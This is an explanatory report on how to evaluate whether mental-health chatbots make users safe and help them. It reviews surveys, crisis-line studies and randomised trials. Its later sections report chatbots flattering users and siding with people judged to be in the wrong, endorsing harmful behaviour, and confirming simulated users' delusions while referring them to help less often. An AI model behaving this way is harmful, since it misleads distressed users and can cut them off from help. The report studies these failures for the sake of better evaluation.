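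When respondents ticked the features that made up safety for them, 86.7% chose emotional safety, meaning they could use the chatbot without fear or judgement. Yet the only group of safety items in the final scale concerns data. An evaluator using that scale would learn whether users trusted the chatbot with their privacy, but not whether it had made them feel belittled.

In the survey, the most popular features under the other principles were confidentiality (82.3%), a non-judgemental manner (79.4%), being able to guide the conversation and being able to ask for support (73.1% each), and respect for choices (72.6%). Respondents chose among the features within each principle, so these figures can't be used to rank the principles themselves.

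Lu and colleagues tested which scores were associated with calling the chatbot trauma-informed. Trust had the strongest association among the five groups, with an odds ratio of 3.89 (95% confidence interval 1.73 to 8.77), followed by empowerment at 1.97 and peer support at 1.73. But 92.9% of respondents called their chatbot trauma-informed, including all 113 who came through social media, leaving about 43 people for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the odds ratios.

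### What users describe in their own words

Open questions reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a scale. Sentio's *Original Research* (2025) describes a study in which a Californian family therapy programme analysed written accounts from 243 US adults with ongoing mental health conditions. Participants found chatbots helpful for step-by-step coping advice, comfort when nobody else was awake, and seeing a problem differently. One person pulled over during a panic attack while driving through Chicago, practised calming activities with an AI for about 20 minutes and then drove on.

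Respondents complained most often about generic advice. A few reported that a reply had made a panic attack worse. Others disliked reassuring phrases such as "I'm here for you", which felt false because nobody was there and made some people feel more isolated. A designer might add such phrases to make users feel safe, and a question about whether the chatbot was supportive could miss this effect.

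In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), young people called safety non-negotiable. To them, safety meant knowing who could see their data and how long it would be kept, and having a chatbot that would notice when a user was at risk and direct them to professional help. Some users would therefore feel less safe without a referral, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that referrals always make users feel unsafe.

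Users can also mistake a chatbot for a person. *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) describes Little Window, a chatbot that Chayn, a charity for survivors of gender-based violence, launched in 2017 to direct people to information on its website. When staff read the chat logs, they found that many distressed users thought they were talking to a human, despite being told otherwise. Chayn took the chatbot offline in April 2020. A survivor who feels safe because she believes a person is listening may give the chatbot the top rating, so a survey of felt safety alone could have missed the problem.

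Chayn's first design principle, as ProMo Cymru's *Trauma informed design* presents it, is to make bold choices that put users' physical and emotional safety first. Its next AI tool, Survivor AI (2025), helps people ask online platforms to take down intimate images shared without consent. The tool doesn't converse with users, but it shows them which steps involve a language model and lets them go at their own pace. Chayn still uses calming colours to help people feel safe, but it does not try to maximise the time they spend with the tool. The design decision was careful, but Rossi and colleagues report no data on how users of either product fared, so the case can't establish that the new tool is safer.

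### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Surveys often ask users whether a chatbot's advice was helpful, but the answers can reveal little. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, led by RAND, a US research institute, in February and March 2025. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 92.7% of those users found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

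The team repeated the survey in November 2025 with 1,009 respondents. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91.7% of those who rated the chatbots' advice found it helpful. Only 25.0% found it very helpful, while 66.7% found it somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. Because two of the three possible answers were favourable, the 91.7% includes anyone who got even slight help. The researchers also caution that high ratings may reflect the chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with and flatter users, rather than good advice.

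An item like this is also a poor way to compare groups. In the first survey, Black respondents were much less likely than white respondents to find the advice helpful, with an odds ratio of 0.15. In the second, all 16 Black users gave the same answer, apparently that it had helped, so the researchers couldn't calculate an odds ratio. Only about 15 users in the second survey had found the advice unhelpful, and with so few, a handful of answers can create or erase a difference between groups. Opinion may also have changed within the year.

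### A procedure for asking

An evaluator can ask separately whether users felt threatened, judged or coerced. Asking about particular moments, rather than "Did you feel safe?", makes it harder for users to answer just to be polite.

| Question | Possible answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything in the conversation frighten you or feel like a threat? | No / once / more than once | Threat |
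| How often did you feel judged or talked down to? | Never / once / a few times / often | Judgement |
| Did you feel pushed to say or do something you didn't want to? | No / slightly / strongly | Coercion |
| Did you hold anything back because of how the chatbot might react, or who might see it? | No / something minor / something important | Threat or judgement, through what the user did |
| Who or what did you think was replying? | A person / software / not sure | Whether the feeling rests on a mistake |
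| Which moment felt worst, if any? | The user's own words | Problems that the other questions miss |

Satisfaction and relief should have their own questions, so that the evaluator can see whether they come apart from felt safety.

One optional question is enough during the conversation. It should come at a natural pause, never while the user is describing danger. Showing it in only a random tenth of conversations lets the evaluator check whether the question itself makes people leave or say less. The evaluator should ask the full set of questions at the end, while users still remember the details. A few days later, the evaluator should repeat the questions and ask whether users now wish they had told the chatbot less, since someone who felt safe during the conversation may later feel exposed.

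Surveying users about whether they felt safe can itself distress them. CCHE's *Examples of trauma-informed evaluation practice* recommends applying SAMHSA's six principles to the evaluation, so that it doesn't add to participants' trauma. In practice, users should be able to skip any question, know who will read their answers and never have to retell what happened to them. The evaluator also needs a plan for answers that reveal immediate danger.

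A survey at the end of a conversation misses people who leave abruptly, and they may be the ones who felt least safe. The evaluator should therefore ask at the start for permission to follow up, and let users choose how to be contacted, because even a subject line that mentions mental health could endanger someone whose partner reads her messages. The sample should include everyone who started a conversation, however soon they left.

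Suppose 1,000 people start a conversation and 400 answer the survey, of whom 360 (90%) felt safe. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 600 felt safe, to 96%, if all of them did. The evaluator can narrow this range by choosing 100 of the 600 at random and sending them a single question with several reminders. If 80 reply and 44 of those (55%) felt safe, the best estimate for the whole group is (360 + 0.55 × 600) ÷ 1,000, or 69%. The 20 who didn't reply leave some doubt, but this estimate is much better founded than the original 90%.

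A pilot with distressed users will show which questions get the same answer from almost everyone. If more than about 90% choose a favourable answer, the evaluator can split the favourable end of the scale into more options, or ask how often something happened instead of whether the user agrees with a statement. Reporting the full spread of answers also helps, as with the 25.0% in the RAND survey.

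The pilot should test whether the questions detect expected differences. If the evaluator randomly assigns some testers to a version of the chatbot that lectures them, those testers should report feeling more judged than the others. If scores for felt safety and satisfaction always rise and fall together, users are probably not distinguishing between the two. The evaluator needs a separate test to find out whether the scores predict later outcomes, a question researchers have also asked about crisis callers' ratings.

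Questions about serious harm are an exception to the 90% rule. Nearly everyone should answer no when asked whether a chatbot threatened them, but the evaluator should keep the question and count the people who say yes. If 2% of 50,000 users felt threatened, those 1,000 people would barely affect an average score.

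## Testing whether feeling helped predicts what happens next

Most research on whether people's ratings of a conversation predict how they fare later comes from crisis lines, where a few teams have asked the same callers about both. For the ratings, the teams asked whether the call had helped, how supportive the counsellor had been, or how suicidal the caller still was at the end. None measured felt safety itself, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

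### Interviews with 437 suicidal callers

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed adults who had phoned the US national hotline while suicidal between April 2020 and August 2021. The team picked 12 call centres to represent the network by region and size. At the end of calls on certain shifts, counsellors asked 1,169 suicidal callers whether researchers could contact them, and 900 (77.0%) agreed. The team sampled at random within each centre, selecting 642 callers in total, and found 22 ineligible, mostly because they denied having been suicidal. Of the remaining 620 callers, 437 (about 70%) gave an interview, 42 declined and the team could not reach 141. The interviews took place an average of 13 days after the call, but the gap ranged from 2 to 97 days, so some callers had far longer than others for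 suicidal thoughts to return.

Counsellors didn't ask callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the people in the most danger are missing, as is anyone who hung up early. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that counsellors may have been selective about whom they asked, and it would be natural to favour callers who sounded grateful.

| Question | Answers (434 people each) |
|---|---|
| How much did the call help you? | A lot 311, a little 113, neither helped nor hurt 7, made things a little worse 3 |
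| To what extent did the call stop you from killing yourself? | A lot 302, a little 81, not at all 7, not at risk of acting 44 |
| Have you had any thoughts of killing yourself since? | Yes 177, no 257 |

So 97.7% said the call had helped and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, yet 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again.

The totals are enough to show that learning a caller felt helped gives an evaluator almost no reason to change their estimate of how likely that caller was to have renewed thoughts. If the same 434 people answered both questions, only ten did not say that the call had helped, so at least 167 of the 177 with renewed thoughts (94%) said that it had. (Three of the 437 callers skipped each question. If a different three skipped each one, the minimum falls to 164.) On the same assumption, between 39.4% and 41.7% of the 424 who felt helped had renewed thoughts,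 compared with 40.8% of everyone.

"A lot" might be more informative than "a little", but we can't tell from the totals. Based on them, anywhere from 54 to 177 of the 311 most satisfied callers could have had suicidal thoughts again.

These results don't show that the calls failed. Without them, the figure might have been 60% or the same 40.8%, and a person can have suicidal thoughts again without acting on them.

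The 88.1% is a poor estimate of suicides prevented, because callers had to judge what they would have done without the call, and some of their answers are hard to reconcile. In the same interview, 111 callers said that they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts when they phoned. Only 51 people said that the call had not stopped them or that they had not been at risk of acting, and three gave no answer. At least 57 callers must therefore have said that the call had stopped them, at least a little, from doing something they had been not at all likely to do. Perhaps they meant that it kept things from getting worse, which would still be a benefit.

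The wording of the question probably matters as well. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) describes follow-up interviews with 380 suicidal callers to eight US centres. Interviewers first asked an open question about how the call had been helpful, and about 14% of these callers volunteered that it had prevented them from harming or killing themselves. That is probably an underestimate, since people rarely list everything when asked an open question, but it is still very far below 88.1%, even allowing for the different callers and years.

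How people are selected for a survey also matters. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 25 of the 74 participants had ever phoned a crisis line, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.12 out of 5 on average. That group is too small to overturn the survey of 437 people, but unlike those respondents, its members weren't chosen by a counsellor at the end of a completed call.

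### Who had suicidal thoughts again

Callers also rated how far the counsellor had made them comfortable sharing their concerns, explored their feelings, empathised, listened and seemed interested. This "connection" scale is closer to felt safety than the question about help, although it doesn't cover threat or coercion. Scores could range from 0 to 15 and averaged 13.85. So few callers gave low scores that the team merged 0 to 12 into one level, leaving four in total.

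Each step up that scale multiplied the odds of renewed suicidal thoughts by 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). The highest level is three steps above the lowest, so the odds there are 0.76³, or 0.44, times those at the lowest. If 55% of callers at the lowest level had renewed thoughts, about 35% would at the highest, with a confidence interval of 24% to 48%. Even the difference between 55% and 48% would be worthwhile, and this result is the best evidence in the study that callers' impressions help predict what happens later.

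The study did not adjust for how suicidal callers were when they phoned, because the team reasoned that this was among the things counsellors were trying to change. That argument is weak for past suicide attempts, which no counsellor can change. Callers in a worse state may have found it harder to connect with anyone and also been more likely to have suicidal thoughts again. It is also unclear whether connection was what mattered. Callers' ratings of practical problem-solving and of how the counsellor handled safety each had an odds ratio of 0.87 per step. Those scales had eight levels, so the difference between top and bottom was about as large as for connection (0.87⁷ is 0.38). Callers who gave high scores on one of the three scales tended to give high scores on the others.

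Other findings are evidence against using helpfulness ratings to predict whether suicidal thoughts return. Of the 31 callers who said they had been extremely likely to act on their suicidal thoughts, 51.6% had such thoughts again, compared with 27.9% of the 111 who said they had been not at all likely to act. Yet the callers at higher risk rated the call no less helpful. The table gives four such comparisons. An odds ratio below 1 in the middle column means lower odds of renewed suicidal thoughts, and one above 1 in the last column means higher odds of saying the call had helped a lot.

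| Comparison | Renewed suicidal thoughts | Call helped a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with the counsellor, per step | Odds ratio 0.76 | Odds ratio 2.09 |
| Extremely likely to act, against not at all likely | 51.6% against 27.9% | No significant difference |
| Already in mental health treatment, against not | 50.3% against 32.6% | No significant difference |
| Made a plan for a future crisis, against did not | No significant difference | 76.6% against 59.0% |

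A service that relied on the last column would miss that callers already in treatment were doing much worse than the others. It would correctly see a benefit from making a plan, even though making one had no detectable effect on whether suicidal thoughts returned. A plan for a future crisis is meant to keep someone alive when the thoughts return, not to prevent them, so their return may be the wrong way to judge the plan.

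### When ratings and outcomes come from one interview

In one interview, Gould and colleagues asked callers about the counsellor, their own state at the time of the call and any suicidal thoughts since. A caller who has had a dreadful fortnight may remember the counsellor as colder than they seemed at the time, or remember having been closer to acting on suicidal thoughts than they were. Either error would make ratings of the counsellor or recalled risk correlate with later suicidal thoughts, even if there was no connection when the call ended.

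A few altered memories can make feeling connected to a counsellor appear to predict fewer renewed thoughts. In a hypothetical group of 400 callers, 160 later have renewed thoughts and 240 do not. During the call, 75% of each group feel connected to the counsellor (120 and 180 people), so connection does not predict renewed thoughts. If one in ten of the 120 remembers the counsellor as distant when the interviewer phones, the interviewer will record 288 people who felt connected, of whom 108 (37.5%) had renewed thoughts, and 112 who did not, of whom 52 (46.4%) had them. These 12 altered memories change the odds ratio from 1 to 0.69.

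Some evidence points against a strong effect of this kind. Callers in treatment had far more renewed thoughts than others but rated the calls about as highly, which would be unexpected if a bad fortnight always made callers remember the call less favorably. Politeness may also have had the opposite effect, hiding a real relationship between ratings and outcomes, because people who feel grateful to the hotline or the interviewer may rate the call highly however they are doing.

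Millstein's dissertation on an earlier group of callers, *Predictors of caller feedback evaluations following crisis and suicide hotline calls*, gives a better idea of what such ratings measure. Millstein compared the evaluations that 710 crisis callers and 349 suicidal callers gave about two weeks after their calls with standardised measures of their mood during the call and at follow-up. The evaluations were related to measured change, so they reflected more than courtesy. But the strongest relationships were between a single question about overall improvement and changes measured up to the follow-up itself. Among suicidal callers, the answer was most closely related to how far hopelessness had fallen between the end of the call and the follow-up.

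Two weeks after a call with a counsellor, a caller who is asked how much she has improved seems to answer largely from how she feels at that moment. Any improvement may have started with the call, a friend, a new prescription or the passage of time. Her answer is a reasonable measure of her current state, but an evaluator can't treat it as an independent rating of the call and then use it to "predict" that same state.

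In principle, the evaluator can fix this problem by recording the rating as the conversation ends and having someone who doesn't know the rating ask about the outcome later.

### What callers reported before hanging up

Some studies have come close to this design, though with measures of distress and suicidal intent in place of ratings of the service.

In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), counsellors assessed 1,085 suicidal callers near the start and at the end of their calls in 2003 and 2004. Interviewers from outside the centres then phoned 380 of them (35.0%) within about three weeks, the same people whose answers to the open question appear above. A caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality (suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts). The counsellor recorded that intent on the day of the call, so later events could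 not have influenced the rating.

Average hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling in the weeks after the call, but intent to die did not. Kalafat and colleagues report that 43.2% of the 380 callers followed up had suicidal thoughts again, 7.4% had made plans and 2.9% (11 people) had made an attempt. They also report that these callers had been at lower risk than those who did not take part in the follow-up, so the rates among all 1,085 were probably higher. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement the calls produced.

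The largest study with suicidal acts as its outcome is *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It studied 2,000 young people who had phoned a Beijing hotline in 2017 or 2018 and were in acute danger, for example because they had attempted suicide in the previous two weeks. Callers rated their hopefulness, distress and suicidal intent from 0 to 100 at the beginning and end of the call. The hotline then phoned them up to six times over a year and reached 1,656 at least once. Of those reached, 271 attempted suicide and seven died by suicide.

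Callers whose distress eased at all during the call had 0.61 times the rate of suicidal acts of other callers (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89). For callers whose suicidal intent eased, the rate was 0.56 times that of the others (0.38 to 0.84). A change that a counsellor can measure in an hour was therefore associated with fewer suicide attempts and deaths over the following year, which is a much harder test than predicting renewed suicidal thoughts after a fortnight.

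Even so, 111 of the 278 callers who later attempted or died by suicide had ended the call less distressed than they began it. Wu and colleagues' design can't establish their conclusion that easing distress and intent reduces later risk. The callers who calmed down may have had problems that were easier to solve. The statistical model that included changes during the call also left out how hopeful and how suicidal callers were at the start of the call.

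Gains in hopefulness did not predict fewer suicidal acts once the team had adjusted for other factors. In an earlier study of high-risk callers in China, *Prospective study of association of characteristics of hotline psychological intervention* (Tong, Conner and colleagues, 2020), supervisors listened to recordings of calls from 778 people and scored the counsellors' skills. Better communication was associated with larger gains in hopefulness, but better assessment of suicide risk was associated with fewer suicidal acts over the next three months, with a hazard ratio of 0.38. Together, the two studies suggest that the skills that make callers more hopeful may not be the ones that reduce suicidal acts. This evidence is tentative because only 48 of the 778 callers attempted or died by suicide, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio is wide (0.18 to 0.85).

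A chatbot evaluation should record how the user felt about the conversation and also measure their suicidal intent at the end, even when they rate the conversation highly.

### Chat and text services

Written services resemble chatbots more closely than phone lines do, but most of their evidence stops when the conversation ends.

*Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) analysed survey answers from 85,877 users of Crisis Text Line, a US service with volunteer counsellors. Only 22.5% of eligible texters answered, and the service did not survey anyone who had needed an emergency rescue. Overall, 86.5% found the conversation helpful. Among suicidal texters, 46.1% reported feeling less suicidal, but the total includes people who skipped the question. Of the 15,081 who answered it, 60.3% felt less suicidal, 33.0% felt the same and 6.7% felt more suicidal.

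An earlier evaluation of the national hotline's chat service used similar questions. About two-thirds of suicidal chatters found the chat helpful, compared with nearly 90% of suicidal texters, but just under half of each group said they felt less suicidal. How the two services compare therefore depends largely on which question is used. Neither comparison shows which service is better, because their users were different people.

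Helpfulness ratings and changes in suicidal feelings can also follow different patterns by age. Texters under 14 had higher odds than those aged 14 to 24 of finding the conversation helpful (odds ratio 1.47). But among suicidal texters, the under-14s also had higher odds of reporting that they felt more suicidal at the end (odds ratio 1.56).

In the text survey, finding the conversation helpful was most strongly associated with feeling that the counsellor was genuinely concerned. Of the texters who strongly agreed that the counsellor was concerned, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. Both answers come from the same short survey, so whether texters generally liked the conversation could account for much of the gap. One rating is also not enough to tell what a person thinks of a service. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*,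 young adults who had used text lines several times described them as "hit or miss".

Counsellors are less sure than users that a conversation helped. In *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, 82.6% of 259 suicidal users who answered a survey said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. Counsellors thought the user felt better after 56% of 4,573 conversations and were unsure about another 34%. The survey covers only a small share of users, probably the more satisfied ones.

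Researchers can get around low survey response rates by analysing the messages themselves, which include those from people who would never fill in a survey. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* reports that users' language about distress, suffering and suicide rose slightly at first but was less frequent by the end of a chat than at the beginning. But people use fewer bleak words when they are saying thank you and goodbye, whatever state they are in, so the decline may not mean that they felt better.

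The chat counselling service krisenchat contacted its young users again. According to *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 120 of 247 had contacted the service or person their counsellor recommended. This is an outcome outside the chat, but without a comparison group, the study can't show how many would have sought help anyway.

### Predicting for a person and choosing between versions

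All these findings compare callers with each other. Those who felt more connected, or calmed down more, tended to do better later. Someone choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know whether the version that makes more users feel safe also leaves fewer of them with renewed suicidal thoughts. They could choose the wrong version even if they relied on a measure that predicts very well which people will do well.

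Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 distressed users to each of two versions of its chatbot. It asks them at the end of the conversation whether they felt safe, and finds out a month later whether they have had suicidal thoughts again.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 900 | 700 |
| Renewed thoughts among them | 342 (38%) | 238 (34%) |
| Did not feel safe | 100 | 300 |
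| Renewed thoughts among them | 58 (58%) | 162 (54%) |
| **Renewed thoughts, all users** | **400 (40%)** | **400 (40%)** |

Within each version, users who felt safe were 20 percentage points less likely to have renewed thoughts, so felt safety is a good predictor in both. Version A made 90% of its users feel safe, compared with 70% for version B, but the rate of renewed thoughts was 40% in both.

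An evaluator who had followed up only version A's users would have wrongly concluded that version B was four points worse. Applying A's rates to B's ratings gives 0.7 × 38% + 0.3 × 58%, or 44%. The company might then have dropped version B.

The same figures could also arise if the versions make no difference to anyone's later thoughts and version A only makes 200 more people feel safe. In that case, the table implies that 104 of those 200 (52%) have renewed thoughts. That rate is slightly lower than the rate among version B's users who felt unsafe, and much higher than the rate among version B's users who felt safe. Moving these 200 people from the unsafe group to the safe group therefore raises the rate in both groups, although nobody's outcome has changed.

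Alternatively, feeling safe may actually protect people. Version A makes an extra 20 in every 100 users feel safe. If that makes each of them 20 percentage points less likely to have renewed thoughts, A's overall rate should be four points lower. Something else about A might cancel that reduction, such as leaving out an awkward question that would have led some users to seek help. The table is consistent with both this explanation and the first, and in both cases felt safety favours A even though its overall rate is no lower.

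A comparison of felt safety could even favour the worse product. If version B's rates were 30% and 50% instead of 34% and 54%, its overall rate would be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50%, or 36%. Version B would then be the better product, but the comparison would still favour A by 20 points.

A valid surrogate measure must do more than predict the later outcome. When a change to the service shifts the surrogate, the size and direction of that shift must reliably indicate how the change affects the outcome. Ideally, the change affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so among people who felt equally safe, outcomes would not depend on which version of the service they used.

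The example fails that test, because version B's rates are four points lower both among users who felt safe and among those who did not. But comparing users who felt equally safe can mislead, because the company randomised which version people used but not how safe they felt, and the version influences who feels safe. If the first explanation is right, version B's apparent four-point advantage within each group isn't real either.

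Repeated experiments would give better evidence. The company would run a series of randomised comparisons and record the differences in felt safety and in later suicidal thoughts for each. If larger gains in felt safety regularly came with larger falls in suicidal thoughts, the company could use felt safety to forecast the result of the next comparison. The comparison of versions A and B provides one data point, a 20-point gain in felt safety with no fall in suicidal thoughts. The series would also have to include the kind of change the company wants to judge, because ten experiments with gentler wording would provide little evidence about the effect of removing a helpline message.

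Measuring only felt safety is appealing because it takes far fewer people than measuring what happens later. With the usual 80% power and 5% threshold, a trial needs only about 59 people per version to detect a difference in felt safety between 90% and 70%. To detect a fall in renewed thoughts from 40% to 36%, it needs about 2,300 per version, all of whom must answer at follow-up. Ten comparisons of that size would require about 46,000 people. Very few crisis lines could manage that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

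Crisis-line research has no such series of trials. Hoffberg and colleagues counted two randomised trials. One followed callers only until they hung up, and the reviewers doubted the results of the other. Nobody can estimate from these trials how much suicidal thoughts or attempts fall when callers' ratings improve, so neither perceived help nor felt safety has been validated as a surrogate for these outcomes.

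Ratings might still help a service decide which users to contact again, since that requires only prediction, but the service would need other information too. If version A's staff followed up only the users who had not felt safe, they would miss 342 of the 400 people who went on to have suicidal thoughts.

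## Finding out why comfort and benefit come apart

Crisis-line researchers lack trials that record both how people rated the help and how they fared compared with a control group. Researchers in other fields have run such trials, and in some of them people were grateful for help that had no measurable benefit.

### Popular help that failed in trials

Psychological debriefing, which spread in the 1980s, aims to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Soon after an accident, an assault or a disaster, a debriefer takes the person through what happened, encourages them to express their feelings and explains that such reactions are normal. Supporters cited debriefing's popularity as a sign that it met a need, and some banks and police forces made it compulsory.

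*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 trials, most of them poorly conducted, of a single debriefing session within a month of a traumatic event. Debriefing neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress. In one trial, the odds of having PTSD a year later were 2.51 times as high in the debriefed group as in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). If 10% of the comparison group had PTSD, about 22% of the debriefed group would have it. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

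Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues (2003), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed patients for longer. They randomly assigned 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents to a one-hour debriefing or to none, and reassessed 61 of them three years later. By then, the debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble with everyday life. Post-traumatic symptoms differed mainly among the patients who were most distressed at the start, who had recovered unless they had been debriefed. Only 17 patients were in that group, and the debriefed ones had worse injuries, so the trial is better evidence that debriefing didn't help than that it did harm. The researchers suspect that talking through the accident so early disrupted normal recovery or led patients to dwell on it.

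Small and colleagues (BMJ, 2000) tested debriefing in a randomised trial of 1,041 women in Melbourne who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum. Of those who talked about the birth with a midwife, 94% rated the session as helpful. Six months later, 17% of the debriefing group were depressed, compared with 14% of those given standard care. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the benefit that the ratings implied.

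The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts found a similar gap between felt and measured benefit over a much longer period. From 1939, its staff matched 506 boys in pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. For about five years, the counsellors visited the boys' families and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men 30 years after the programme ended. About two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said it had helped them, yet as a group they had done worse than the controls on crime, illness, early death and work. A later follow-up, when most of the men had died, found no difference in mortality, so part of the reported harm has not held up, but there is still no measured benefit to match what the men reported.

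### Reassurance that has to be repeated

A woman notices her heart racing and fears that she is seriously ill. She describes the feeling to a chatbot, reads that panic is the more likely cause, and feels better within a minute. The relief rewards her for asking, and she doesn't find out that the fear would have passed without an answer. When the doubt returns, she asks again, perhaps about a slightly different symptom, and the chatbot will answer at any hour, long after a husband would have gotten tired of the question. Clinicians know this cycle from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat an action to quiet an intrusive fear.

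*Reassurance Robots* (2026) examined posts on an OCD forum and found more than 25 that described compulsions involving AI. People used chatbots to seek reassurance, to confess or to make decisions for them. Many recognized their compulsions, described them in clinical terms and asked other members how to stop. One described getting reassurance about one worry, then asking about a new one, and ending up with worse OCD. Another had asked a chatbot for reassurance because they feared they would otherwise harm themselves, so a chatbot that abruptly refuses may also do damage. The posts show that the cycle occurs, but not how common it is or whether chatbots reinforce it more than search engines and relatives do.

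Reassurance can also help people learn to interpret their symptoms. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) is a researcher's first-person account of using ChatGPT during panic attacks for three years. Some answers reassured the author but left them wanting to check again. Over time, though, the author went from searching for serious illnesses to recognising familiar symptoms more calmly and getting on with the day. The paper proposes designing chatbots for "closure", which means helping a person stop checking. It distinguishes a chatbot's suggestion to stop from a recorded change in checking, and compulsive checking from monitoring that a care plan requires.

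To detect the cycle, an evaluator has to link conversations by the same user. Suppose a user has six conversations in just over three weeks, and her anxiety falls from eight to three on a ten-point scale each time. Analysed separately, these are six successes. But if the gaps between them shrink from ten days to six, four, two and one, and she still arrives at eight every time, the relief isn't lasting. If she were learning to cope, the gaps would lengthen or she would arrive less anxious. A worsening illness could produce the same pattern, so the evaluator also needs a randomised comparison. This could compare a version of the chatbot that answers freely each time with one that answers once and then helps the user tolerate the remaining doubt.

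### Agreement that users take for good advice

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually tell only their own side. If the chatbot agrees with them, they feel understood and become more certain that they're right, so they have less reason to apologise or ask what the other person thinks. They also rate the conversation highly. If the developer trains the next model on such ratings, that model will agree even more readily.

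Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* summarises a 2026 *Science* study that tested several of these steps. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users 49% more often than people did. When users described harmful or illegal behaviour, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, has slightly different totals but gives the methods in detail. In one test, the models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 47% higher. This apparently means 47 percentage points higher, or about 86% rather than 57%, because the preprint charts it as a difference from the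 human rate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a written dispute and read one AI reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 800 people a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

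People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other chatbot. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

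The experiment compared an agreeing chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the gap came from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. It measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they apologised. Less apology also isn't always worse, because the real conflicts were ambiguous and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, so the size of the effect on severely distressed users is unknown.

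Asking users whether the advice was balanced would not have exposed the problem, because participants described both chatbots as objective equally often. An evaluator can learn more by counting how often the replies mention the other person and consider their point of view, since the agreeable chatbot did both less often. Before release, the evaluator can also test versions of the chatbot on disputes that outsiders have already judged, and check whether the versions users rate most highly are the ones that most often side with the person in the wrong.

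### Agreement with delusional beliefs

Agreeing with a person's delusion can cut them off from help. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that it has chosen him for a mission. The chatbot accepts the premise, and he feels understood. Each later reply builds on the earlier ones, which makes the belief more awkward to question. Relatives who doubt the mission begin to look hostile by comparison. If he then describes wanting to hurt himself as part of the mission, the chatbot may treat this as another step in the story.

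When a patient has a delusion, clinicians try to acknowledge the fear or loneliness without endorsing the belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots do the same. The researchers drew on 40 published cases to create 30 fictional users who were emotionally dependent on an AI, believed it was sentient or godlike, or believed they had a spiritual mission. An AI model played these users in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. To isolate the effect of the delusion, the researchers matched each conversation with a delusional user to one in which the user was equally distressed but had no delusion.

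When simulated users were delusional, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion at all. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller models. In the last quarter of each conversation, users disclosed thoughts of harming themselves or others. At this stage, OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, directed distressed users without delusions to help in 37.2% of its replies, but delusional users in only 8.3%. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often with delusional users.

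The weaker models detected the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of these late turns, with or without a delusion. The difference was in what they did next. Long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were correlated with fewer interventions in conversations with delusional users (−0.44), but with slightly more in the matching conversations without delusions (+0.26). Validating the user's emotions was correlated with fewer interventions in both, so it can't explain the difference between them.

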